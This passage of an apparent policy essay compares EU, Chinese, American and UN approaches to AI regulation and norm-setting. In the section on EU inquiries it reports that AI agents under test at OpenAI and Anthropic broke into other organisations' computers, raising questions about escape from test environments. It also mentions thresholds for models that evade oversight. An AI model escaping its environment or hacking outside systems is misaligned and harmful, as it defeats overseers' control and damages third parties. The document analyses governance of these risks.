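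Both drafts borrow the European idea that duties should grow with risk, and both distinguish developers, providers and users. The model law puts risky products on a "negative list" and requires a government licence for them, while other products need only registration. The scholars' draft has a category of "critical AI", which includes systems used in critical infrastructure and the largest foundation models, the Chinese counterpart of general-purpose models. Acharya would call this grafting, since China already used negative lists to control foreign investment and its Cybersecurity Law already singled out "critical information infrastructure".

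Both Chinese drafts also omit the Act's top tier, a list of banned practices that restricts how the police use live facial recognition. Both add long chapters on promoting AI, with state support for computing power and data. The scholars' draft would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission under certain conditions, which is close to the opposite of the European copyright duty. The model law is stricter than the Act in one respect, because a Chinese company on the negative list would have to wait for official approval, while most European providers of high-risk systems may check their own compliance.

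The EU and Chinese ethics principles of 2019, which Fung and Etienne compared, already used fairness in different senses. The European experts wanted to protect individuals in particular demographic groups, defined by gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese committee wrote about upgrading all industries, reducing the gap between regions and preventing data monopolies. Fung and Etienne describe the European principles as setting prohibitions and the Chinese ones as promoting goals. This difference helps explain why the scholars adopted the Act's tiers, left out its bans and added a chapter on growth. Leaving out the bans also serves a one-party state's interest in keeping its police unrestricted.

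Fung and Etienne also judged in 2021 that Beijing was unlikely to regulate AI "with a broad brush" before wide use had shown serious harm in particular areas. They were right about broad regulation. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan, and the legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI for the first time. They were less accurate in expecting Beijing to wait for harm, because its rules on generative AI took effect within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

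One reason for the delay is that China already has narrower AI rules, which reduce the need for a single law. The University of Turku survey describes a series of them, which Chinese officials call "small steps and targeted cuts". Several departments usually issue each rule together: four for the labelling of AI-generated content, seven for generative AI, and ten for ethics review. Each department has its own powers to defend, and a general law would have to rank them. It would also fix duties that regulators can now adjust from one campaign to the next. The leadership also worries about burdening an industry that is catching up with the American one. Europe's postponement of its own rules has probably helped those who want to wait. In November 2026 the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation, but this does not commit the government to one comprehensive act.

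Influence between Brussels and Beijing may run both ways. China issued binding rules on deepfakes in November 2022 and has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The equivalent European duties began in August 2026. But the Commission had proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, so neither side was clearly first, and both may simply have responded to the same problem.

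### Rights protection or protectionism

European officials reply that the Act protects people and applies to every company alike. Mistral, for example, has the same duties as OpenAI. When Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025, a Commission spokeswoman answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate business in its territory in line with its democratic values. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice, similarly told a conference in May 2026 that "our digital sovereignty ultimately rests on our democratic sovereignty," according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘When data moves, privacy rights travel with it’* (2026).

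The postponements are a fair test of this reply because they show which duties the EU gave up when compliance became expensive. The final amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by one year for AI built into products such as medical devices. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the Act does not apply directly to machinery, and presents the package as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

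Legislators delayed the rules on hiring, credit and policing, which protect individual rights most directly, but kept to schedule the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. This appears to support suspicions in Washington that the Act targets American companies, and makes the European account of it as a rights measure harder to defend. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Danish Standards, supports a more innocent explanation, that the technical standards for high-risk systems were unfinished. The Code for general-purpose models was ready. The delay also benefits American companies that sell hiring or credit software. In the same amendment, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, legislators banned AI tools that undress people in photographs. That ban clearly protects individual rights, and it binds European companies too.

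The standards explanation seems to account better for the timetable, while the exemption for machinery looks like ordinary industrial policy. There was earlier evidence of such motives. Chun and colleagues note that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, lobbied openly during the Act's negotiation for exemptions that would help Mistral. The final Act exempts some open models, but not those with systemic risk.

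Europe's drive for technological sovereignty complicates the reply further. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, is responsible for the AI Office. She enforces the rules on American models and also promotes European alternatives to them. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Washington supports its own industry too, and subsidies do not make a safety rule protectionist, but they do give the enforcer an interest in the outcome. The best evidence of whether enforcement is protectionist will be how the Commission treats a European company that breaks the same rule.

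Some Chinese observers share the American suspicion. Zhao Yongsheng, an economist at a Beijing university, told 冯 that the EU had long used fines in place of tariffs to deal with American technology giants, and that earlier American administrations had tacitly put up with it. He was talking about digital fines in general, not the AI Act specifically. Like the *Qiushi* commentary that found Europe too strict for innovation, his remark suggests that Chinese writers can borrow the Act's categories without accepting the EU's account of its purpose.

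### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first cases under the new powers concern the summer's incidents, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent information requests in late August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The geographic spread of these companies supports the claim of equal treatment.

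OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the questions to providers of the most advanced models included whether the models ran in environments they could not escape. On the same day, the Act's expert panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

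On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month. The decision could slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Neither company commented at first. Chinese state television reported the plan without praising or criticizing it. Its report, as carried by Yicai in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), also mentioned wider worries about AI's "loss of control".

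Both companies signed the Code that Meta refused to sign. Borak's report also mentions a hacking incident at Meta, but Meta is not among the reported targets. The Commission may have good reasons for this difference, based on the facts of each case. If it doesn't, other companies could conclude that signing the Code attracts attention and offers little protection.

The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give this view some support, because they treat a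 model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, well before release. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company could argue that a duty attached to products cannot begin before a product exists.

The dispute is applicatory contestation in a legal setting, since nobody says that escaped agents are acceptable. It also shows a limit of spreading safety norms through the market. The Commission's power over a foreign company comes from the company's sales in the EU, and a model can do serious damage in a laboratory before anyone sells it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have to ask Parliament and governments, which have just spent months loosening the Act, to amend it.

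## Rival declarations and organisations

A government that dislikes another power's safety rules can write its own text, present it in a forum where it has more support, and gather enough signatures to make it look international too. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called this practice "contested multilateralism" in 2014. They found that some dissatisfied governments move an issue to another existing institution, while others create a competing one. China has done both, taking its AI proposals to the UN from 2023 and founding WAICO in 2026.

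Disputes over AI safety norms usually start with a complaint about who wrote them, and China had some grounds for one. On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that does not include China, published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The Bletchley summit opened two days later. Britain had invited China over the objections of some British politicians, and China signed the summit's declaration on AI risks on the first day. On the second day ten governments and the EU agreed with leading companies to test new models before and after release, but China was not part of that agreement.

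### Who signed at the four summits

Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, each with its own text.

| Summit and subject of the text | United States | China | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023: risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement on severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
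| Paris, February 2025: "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026: access to AI and its benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At the Seoul summit, ministers agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Their examples included models that help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and models that evade human oversight. Chinese officials attended but did not sign, and Beijing does not seem to have explained why in public. It probably did not object to thresholds in general, since the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' pledge at the same summit. The choice of forum may have mattered more. Six weeks later, China hosted its own conference and issued the Shanghai Declaration, which supports the UN as the main platform for AI governance, according to Li and Li's *Can't leave China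 out of AI* (2024).

The Seoul summit also produced an international network of AI safety institutes. Its founders were the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, the same eleven parties that had made the testing agreement at Bletchley. Li and Li, two scholars writing for China Daily, say China stayed out because it wanted to keep its distance from Western-dominated norm-making. But they also argue that others must not exclude China, so they present its absence as both its own choice and a wrong done to it. China had no comparable institute in 2024, but this cannot fully explain its absence, because Germany and Italy signed without one. Most likely the founders never asked China, since they wanted a small group of governments that already trusted one another. The members later ran joint tests and so developed shared methods without Chinese laboratories.

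Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. American officials gave no detailed explanation, but Vance used his speech to attack regulation and warned that a partnership with an authoritarian regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" probably also made the United States less willing to sign, because the new administration was removing both ideas from its own policies. China gave up almost nothing by signing, because the declaration required nothing specific, and its signature placed it alongside France, India and the EU while the United States stayed out.

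All three powers and Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with more than 80 other governments, in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. Its text can be reconciled with his position because it relies on voluntary measures and addresses safety only after access and economic growth. Of the four texts, only the Seoul statement gave governments a definite technical task. China refused to sign it, while the EU signed all four.

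The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, also opened a treaty for signature in September 2024, the Framework Convention on AI. Parties must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people whose rights an AI system violates can seek a remedy. Each party has some choice in how it deals with private companies, and the treaty exempts work to protect national security. Li and Li report 57 signatories, but that seems to be the number of states that negotiated the text. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the EU, Britain and the United States under Biden. The treaty does not bind the United States unless it ratifies, and Trump is unlikely to seek ratification.

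China did not negotiate the convention, so it can join only after the treaty has entered into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party. Chinese diplomats could fairly call this exclusionary. Even if invited, Beijing would have trouble with the content, because the treaty gives individuals rights against their own government's use of AI.

### Safety and development in the Chinese texts

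Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General within a week (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). China therefore had a text in the UN's files more than a week before the Bletchley summit.

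The Initiative has real safety content, including risk-based testing and human control, and it also covers privacy and discrimination, as Global Times reported at the time. Other clauses concern what governments owe one another. In one, quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a notice from an association of privacy professionals, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. In the opening of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), China asks all countries to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a formula that Xi has used since 2014. "Common" and "cooperative" security were the two names of the European idea whose spread to ASEAN Acharya traced. In the Initiative, the formula lets Beijing treat American technology controls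 as a breach of a shared security norm, a use the Europeans did not intend.

Premier Li Qiang's thirteen-point plan followed in July 2025, a few days after the White House published its own, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The plan itself, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), opens by presenting safety as something that countries can achieve only through solidarity. One of its points deals mainly with safety, proposing risk assessment, stricter management of riskier systems, sharing of information about threats, and emergency response. Most of the others concern industry, computing infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for developing countries.

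The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference of July 2026 gives safety more room. Four of the fifteen points in the Chinese text, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), are about it:

- Governments should build laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI under human control.
- Because frontier models could threaten finance, electricity, communications and transport, the world's leading AI companies should develop them prudently, with the necessary guardrails.
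- Developers should set limits on what AI agents may decide and keep a record of what they do.
- Governments should stop terrorists and organized criminals from misusing AI, and set up international arrangements for managing crises.

These points are more specific than anything in the 2025 plan, and the one on infrastructure probably reflects the leap in hacking ability that Anthropic announced with its Mythos model in the spring. The burden is uneven, because the demand for prudence applies to "globally leading" companies, most of which are American. The document sets no thresholds and provides no way to check whether a company has been prudent.

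The other points are mostly about growth, and they too are worded carefully to limit obligations. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), in the official English version published by Beijing Review, encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner" but respects "the independent choices of enterprises", so a Chinese company may keep its models closed. A later point calls for fair competition among companies from every country and for stable supply chains. It names nobody, but it reads as a complaint about chip controls.

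A chair's statement is the host's own summary, and delegations do not sign it. The attendance of officials from more than 100 countries and organizations therefore shows little about what they accepted. In the statement, the hosts expressed concern about the fragmentation of AI governance, and a few paragraphs later they announced a new organization headquartered in Shanghai.

### WAICO

Foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other governments signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 16 July 2026, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres looked on. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) summarizes the organization's purposes as promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The chair's statement describes the aim more narrowly, as helping Global South countries catch up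 in AI, and does not mention safety in that passage. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also described it narrowly in November, telling reporters that the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for those countries, according to Xinhua.

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, together with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries joined at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By August, 38 countries had joined. On 6 November, China became the first member to ratify, by a decision of its legislature's Standing Committee.

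WAICO's 38 first members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread quickly. No major Western democracy was among them, although Britain, France and Germany joined the Beijing-founded Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 over Washington's objections. European governments may have found a development bank easier to share with China than an AI organization. The bank also offered them contracts and a voice in lending, whereas WAICO has less to offer a country with its own AI industry.

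### Whether subsidiarity suits a great power

Chinese diplomats describe these texts in terms close to Acharya's idea of norm subsidiarity, in which weaker states write rules to protect their autonomy from stronger ones. Some evidence supports this description, since China was outside the G7 code, the Bletchley testing agreement, the institute network and the European convention, and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips.

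But China also has a permanent seat on the Security Council and the strongest AI industry outside the United States, and it signed three of the four summit texts. Exclusion alone is therefore a poor test, and it matters more whether China accepts the restraints it proposes for others. India did so after Bandung by staying out of the great-power alliances that Nehru opposed. One clause of China's 2023 Initiative meets this standard on paper. Under it, anyone who supplies AI abroad should respect the receiving country's sovereignty, and that would include Chinese exporters. Basu doubts that it would work this way in practice. He expects that any large language model from a Chinese company might censor subjects such as the right to protest, wherever a customer runs it. If he is right, a foreign government that buys such a model also imports some of Beijing's content rules.

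The principle of subsidiarity suits WAICO's smaller members better than it suits China, its founder. Laos, Togo and Tanzania had no part in the Bletchley summit or the network of AI safety institutes. Joining an organization that trains their officials and gives them a vote could well increase their autonomy, depending on whether they could ever outvote China.

### The American alternative

Under Biden, Washington worked through the summits and the institute network. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 replaced this with efforts to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies" and to export the American "AI stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications together. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The Commerce Department runs a programme in which groups of companies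 offer such packages to foreign buyers. The lead companies must be American, and no participant, including subcontractors and local partners, may come from or be controlled by a "country of concern". The South China Morning Post traced the definition to a defence law that lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The Action Plan also tells officials to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on how to interpret and control AI systems, but it does not ask other governments to adopt these safety measures. Abroad, Washington judges whether a system is trustworthy mainly by who makes it. It ignores the claim that all states share a duty to prevent harm and promotes a rival norm, even if American officials would not call it one.

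In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earth minerals. Basu's view that American AI diplomacy had no agenda beyond countering China was therefore a little too severe even in May 2026. The declaration's seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and 25 countries had signed by August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June, 35 governments, presumably including some of the same ones, signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement.

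Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 and the United States launched Pax Silica that December, so WAICO cannot have originated as a response to the American declaration, although IAPP's *A view from DC* interprets it that way. Pax Silica may have made Beijing hurry, or encouraged some governments to sign.

### Influence or access

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) voice the American suspicion in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, arguing that whoever sets the standards keeps a commercial advantage. If Chinese approaches to regulation spread, they expect Chinese companies to enter foreign markets more easily and American ones to face higher costs and awkward political choices. Basu suggests China could spread its approaches through diplomacy, and expects it to build agreement inside WAICO first and then coordinate members' positions at the UN. China already has some practice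 at this through a group of friends of AI capacity-building, which it chairs with Zambia and which includes about eighty countries and UN bodies.

For many members the attraction is more practical. On 17 July the Chinese government announced measures to help other countries with data, computing power, open-source models and applications, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). State media have also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Chinese models are already popular, and Stanciuc cites Hugging Face figures that put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models above three billion in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026.

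The download figures support the access reading less than they seem to, because anyone can download Qwen without joining anything. The models explain China's reputation better than they explain the decision to sign. The main thing poorer countries lack is computing power, and American export controls leave China with few advanced chips to spare. Both readings could also be true, because a government can gain influence by offering something useful. One test is whether WAICO helps members that vote against China at the UN or buy American systems, but it has hardly begun to operate.

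In May 2026, before WAICO existed, Basu found that developing countries use Chinese AI products without endorsing China's vision. He also wrote that they had not backed Beijing's new institutions, but dozens of governments signed the WAICO agreement within three months. His distinction between using Chinese tools and adopting Chinese norms has held up better. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention the day it opened for signature and joined WAICO two years later. Brazil, a founding member of WAICO, has a Senate-approved AI bill with risk tiers much like Europe's. Such governments seem to be collecting memberships, so their signatures are poor evidence of what they believe about AI safety. The same caution applies to governments that signed American texts.

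India stayed out of WAICO although Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, had joined. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, suggests security concerns and strategic alignment as possible reasons and warns that India could lose influence over future rules. India had hosted the New Delhi summit five months before the signing and may not have wanted to become a junior member of another country's project. That would fit the expectation that concern for status makes rivals reluctant to adopt each other's norms.

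Washington has tried to end double membership. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of its Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. Stanciuc notes that the department had not sent the letter by mid-August and that the draft named neither China nor WAICO, but its target was fairly obvious. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post identified Kazakhstan as the only country then known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, and said its dual membership had alarmed officials in Washington.

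Pressure is strongest in Southeast Asia, where Singapore helped found Pax Silica while Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei joined WAICO. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, says in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that such pressure is old but that both powers are now more willing to apply it publicly. A photograph in Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) shows people in Manila marching against Pax Silica in August. China and the United States are competing to bring ASEAN's members into forums that the two powers designed, whereas ASEAN's members once drew rival powers into a security forum of their own design.

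Kazakhstan faces no conflict between Pax Silica and WAICO, at least on safety. Pax Silica is about supply chains, and Chinese officials have not publicly mentioned any WAICO requirement for models to pass tests or for members to report accidents. Strict duties would make either group harder to join, and both founders are still looking for members.

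## How UN negotiations change safety language

The founders of WAICO and Pax Silica wrote their texts first and then looked for governments willing to sign. In the UN General Assembly, a government promoting a text has to win over members it did not choose, and all 193 have one vote each. The Assembly's AI resolutions are not binding, but governments still argue over single words. Diplomats like to reuse wording that everyone has already accepted because it is hard to object to, so phrases often carry over from one resolution to the next. Comparing successive texts shows which parts of a safety norm rivals keep when they have to write it together.

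### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, titled *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. American diplomats built it around the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The resolution defines such systems as reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights, "privacy preserving" and responsible, at every stage from early design to withdrawal. It lists 17 measures for governments to encourage, including tests for risks before release, ways for users and outsiders to report accidents and misuse, labels for AI-generated content, and human oversight of automated decisions. The measures are voluntary, and each government may adapt them to its national priorities.

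China was not among the 55 governments that sponsored the draft of 11 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking Chinese support since December, and that the United States took comments from 120 countries. Developing countries obtained new wording on AI's threat to jobs and on the electricity and broadband needed to use AI. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, and by then 123 countries, including China, had co-sponsored it.

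Development was already prominent in this American text. Governments first resolve to close the gaps between and within countries in access to AI. The next paragraph sets a condition on safety, that the standard should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and fair access to its benefits. Governments that find safety rules burdensome can quote this condition, as can poor countries that suspect the rules exist to keep them out.

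The UN General Assembly then adopted China's own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311), on 1 July 2024. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need for AI. The resolution repeats the American decision on digital divides almost word for word, reaffirms 78/265 and copies much of its definition of safe AI, but leaves out "privacy preserving" and "responsible". The omission of privacy is probably deliberate, because Siddiqui and colleagues had found that it was the only category of risk on which Chinese and American documents overlapped less than moderately. The Chinese text also has no clause on testing before release or on reporting accidents.

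The Chinese-sponsored UN resolution uses the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a clause about trade, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life of such AI systems. When it was adopted, the US Treasury had just proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that day that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

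China thus adapted the American norm by keeping the claim that AI should be safe, tying it to its own priority of development, and cutting back the procedures. Fu's attack on the American investment rule was applicatory contestation, because he argued that the rule violated wording Washington had accepted.

The Chinese text had more than 140 sponsors. Lederer describes the United States as supporting the text but does not count it among the sponsors, whereas China formally co-sponsored the American text. Fu thanked Washington for its positive role and called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general". On safety, however, the American text is more specific, since only it sets out what governments might do. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) presented the adoption as proof of China's "pivotal role".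 Each power could claim leadership at home, and each could support the other's text without losing much status because an adopted resolution belongs to the whole Assembly.

### Drafts without authors

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of promises about digital technology. In it they decided to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI, and left the details to a later resolution. Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain co-facilitated the negotiations on that resolution. They held the first consultation on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, so his administration did nearly all the American bargaining.

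Costa Rica and Spain were intermediaries between Beijing and Washington, much as ASEAN was in Acharya's account of common security. Their drafts do not name the governments that proposed changes. In their letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that they had used members' edits and had added "bridging proposals" where members disagreed. A new phrase may therefore come from one government, from a bargain among several or from the two ambassadors. Readers can safely attribute a change to a particular power only when that power said publicly what it wanted.

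The Scientific Panel lost some of its proposed functions early. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators' February summary of the first consultations, described a Panel that would scan for future developments, offer "early warnings" about fast-moving AI technologies and assess AI systems' capabilities. The zero draft of 19 March, the first full text, omitted the early warnings but kept capabilities among the subjects of the Panel's assessments. By revision 1, in May, those subjects were only opportunities, risks and impacts, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

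Revision 1 also had the Panel synthesize and analyse existing research. In its comments on the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business federation, had asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research and for "model biases" to be removed from the Panel's tasks. Both changes appear in the later drafts, though other participants may have asked for them too. ICC also suggested that the Panel draw on the work of AI safety institutes, but neither revisions 2 to 4 nor the adopted text mentions them. In revision 2 the co-facilitators added that the Panel's annual report must be "non-prescriptive", so the scientists can describe a danger but should not tell governments what to do about it.

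These cuts matter most for frontier AI. Setting the kind of risk thresholds that the Seoul statement called for requires judging what models can do. A panel with a duty to give early warnings would also have had to say publicly when a capability was becoming dangerous.

For the Global Dialogue, however, negotiators strengthened the language on safety. The zero draft's tasks for the Dialogue included sharing good practice, supporting development, protecting human rights and helping different countries' rules to work together, but not safety or human oversight. Revision 1 added both, and both remain in the adopted text. Negotiators thus made safety a subject for governments to discuss while taking away part of the Panel's job of measuring it, which in Acharya's terms is adapting the norm by pruning it.

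### The exclusion of military AI

The United States and China had both kept military AI out of their 2024 resolutions. In revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dated 4 June 2025, the co-facilitators only recalled that the Global Digital Compact dealt with the non-military domain. Three weeks later, in revision 3, they wrote that the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. In revision 4, dated 17 July, they also limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, and the General Assembly adopted that version.

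The last change matters most because revision 4 limited what 40 scientists may work on and what governments may raise in the Dialogue, while revision 3 limited what one document was about. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) had already objected to the mild wording of revision 2. The group, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, feared that the Panel and the Dialogue would have to ignore dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications. That concern applies more strongly to the final text. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's command network, but the Panel may study only the first use.

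The delegation that proposed the wording of revision 3 is not identified in the available statements. The wording comes almost unchanged from the Chinese-led resolution of 2024, but China did not necessarily propose it. The whole Assembly, including the United States, had accepted that resolution, which made its wording the easiest for any delegation to propose, and several governments with large armed forces shared China's interest in the exclusion.

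The dispute was applicatory, meaning that governments disagreed about where the duty to make AI safe stops, though nobody denied that AI should be safe. It also shows that rivals who contest each other's norms sometimes agree on an exception that suits them both. Governments discuss military AI in other UN negotiations.

### Computing power and open models

The change with the clearest origin came in revision 3. On 17 June 2025, Global Partners Digital reported that the Group of 77 and China had said they could not support revision 2. The Group of 77 is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates with China. It wanted arrangements that prioritized support for developing countries and gave governments the leading role.

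A week later the co-facilitators issued revision 3. It expanded the Dialogue's topic on developing countries' needs from two words in revision 2, "capacity gaps", to 41 words covering access to AI applications and help with high-performance computing. The co-facilitators also added a paragraph on assistance from UN agencies, most of it copied from the Chinese-led resolution. These changes met much of the bloc's public complaint within days, which is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording.

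American controls on chip exports make computing power a sensitive subject. The new topic is help for developing countries, and China describes itself as one, so Chinese diplomats could argue that the controls contradict the text, as Fu argued about the investment rule in 2024. American diplomats would probably reply that China does not need that kind of help.

Revision 3 also added open-source software, open data and open AI models to the Dialogue's agenda. The origin of this addition is harder to trace. China had called for open-source sharing since 2023, and its companies release many open models, but the American AI Action Plan, published a month after revision 3, also encouraged open models. In the Chinese-led resolution, governments had noted both the benefits of open models and their "potential risks". The new topic mentions only their development. Omitting the risks is a loss for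 safety, since even TC260, the Chinese standards committee, acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI stayed first on the list of topics, but later drafts added nothing to it and did not restore the tests and accident reports that governments had endorsed in March 2024. Governments that wanted more help with AI pressed for it in the negotiations, and the drafts show no sign that anyone pressed equally hard for detail on safety. Although the Group of 77 openly contested the draft, the result was a norm adapted to its members' priorities.

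The negotiators also disagreed over who should sit on the Panel. Revision 3 allowed at most two members of the same nationality. Revision 4 replaced this with a limit of two from the same institution, and the adopted text includes both limits. The United States and China, which build most frontier AI, can therefore have at most four of the 40 seats between them. This keeps either country from dominating the Panel. It also means fewer members have worked closely with the companies under study, though the Panel can consult outside experts.

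### What the Dialogue should produce

The co-facilitators rewrote one clause in every draft. It concerns what the Dialogue will lead to, beyond two days of speeches a year.

| Text, 2025 | Planned result | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | A summary of each Dialogue | The Dialogue's co-chairs |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A declaration on AI governance, adopted by the Assembly | The co-chairs, through informal consultations |
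| Revision 2, 4 June | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact | The governments conducting the review |
| Revision 3, 24 June | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance | Two co-facilitators, whom the Assembly's president appoints |
| Revision 4, 17 July | A declaration reflecting "common understandings" | Governments, in negotiations under the leaders of the review |
| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings" on priority areas | Governments, in consultations under the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue |

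Governments can quote a General Assembly resolution against one another for years, as Chinese diplomats do with China's. Common understandings only contribute to someone else's review, and governments may never put them into a document of their own. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the resolution planned in revision 3 proved contentious. It describes the last change, which replaced a negotiated declaration with consultations, as the most significant after revision 4.

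Before that change, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández had tried to settle the text quickly. On 17 July they placed revision 4 under a silence procedure, which meant it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before one o'clock the next afternoon. The files attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) include a fifth revision dated 1 August, so at least one delegation presumably objected.

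The United States seems most likely to have sought the change, because the White House published its AI Action Plan between the two revisions. The plan complained about burdensome rules and Chinese influence in international bodies. But no public statement confirms a US role, and others also disliked a negotiated result. ICC, a business lobby, wanted non-binding outcomes so that participants could exchange experience without being "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, opposed results negotiated by governments alone because civil society would have no part in them. A vague clause could satisfy both organisations as well as a government hostile to global rules.

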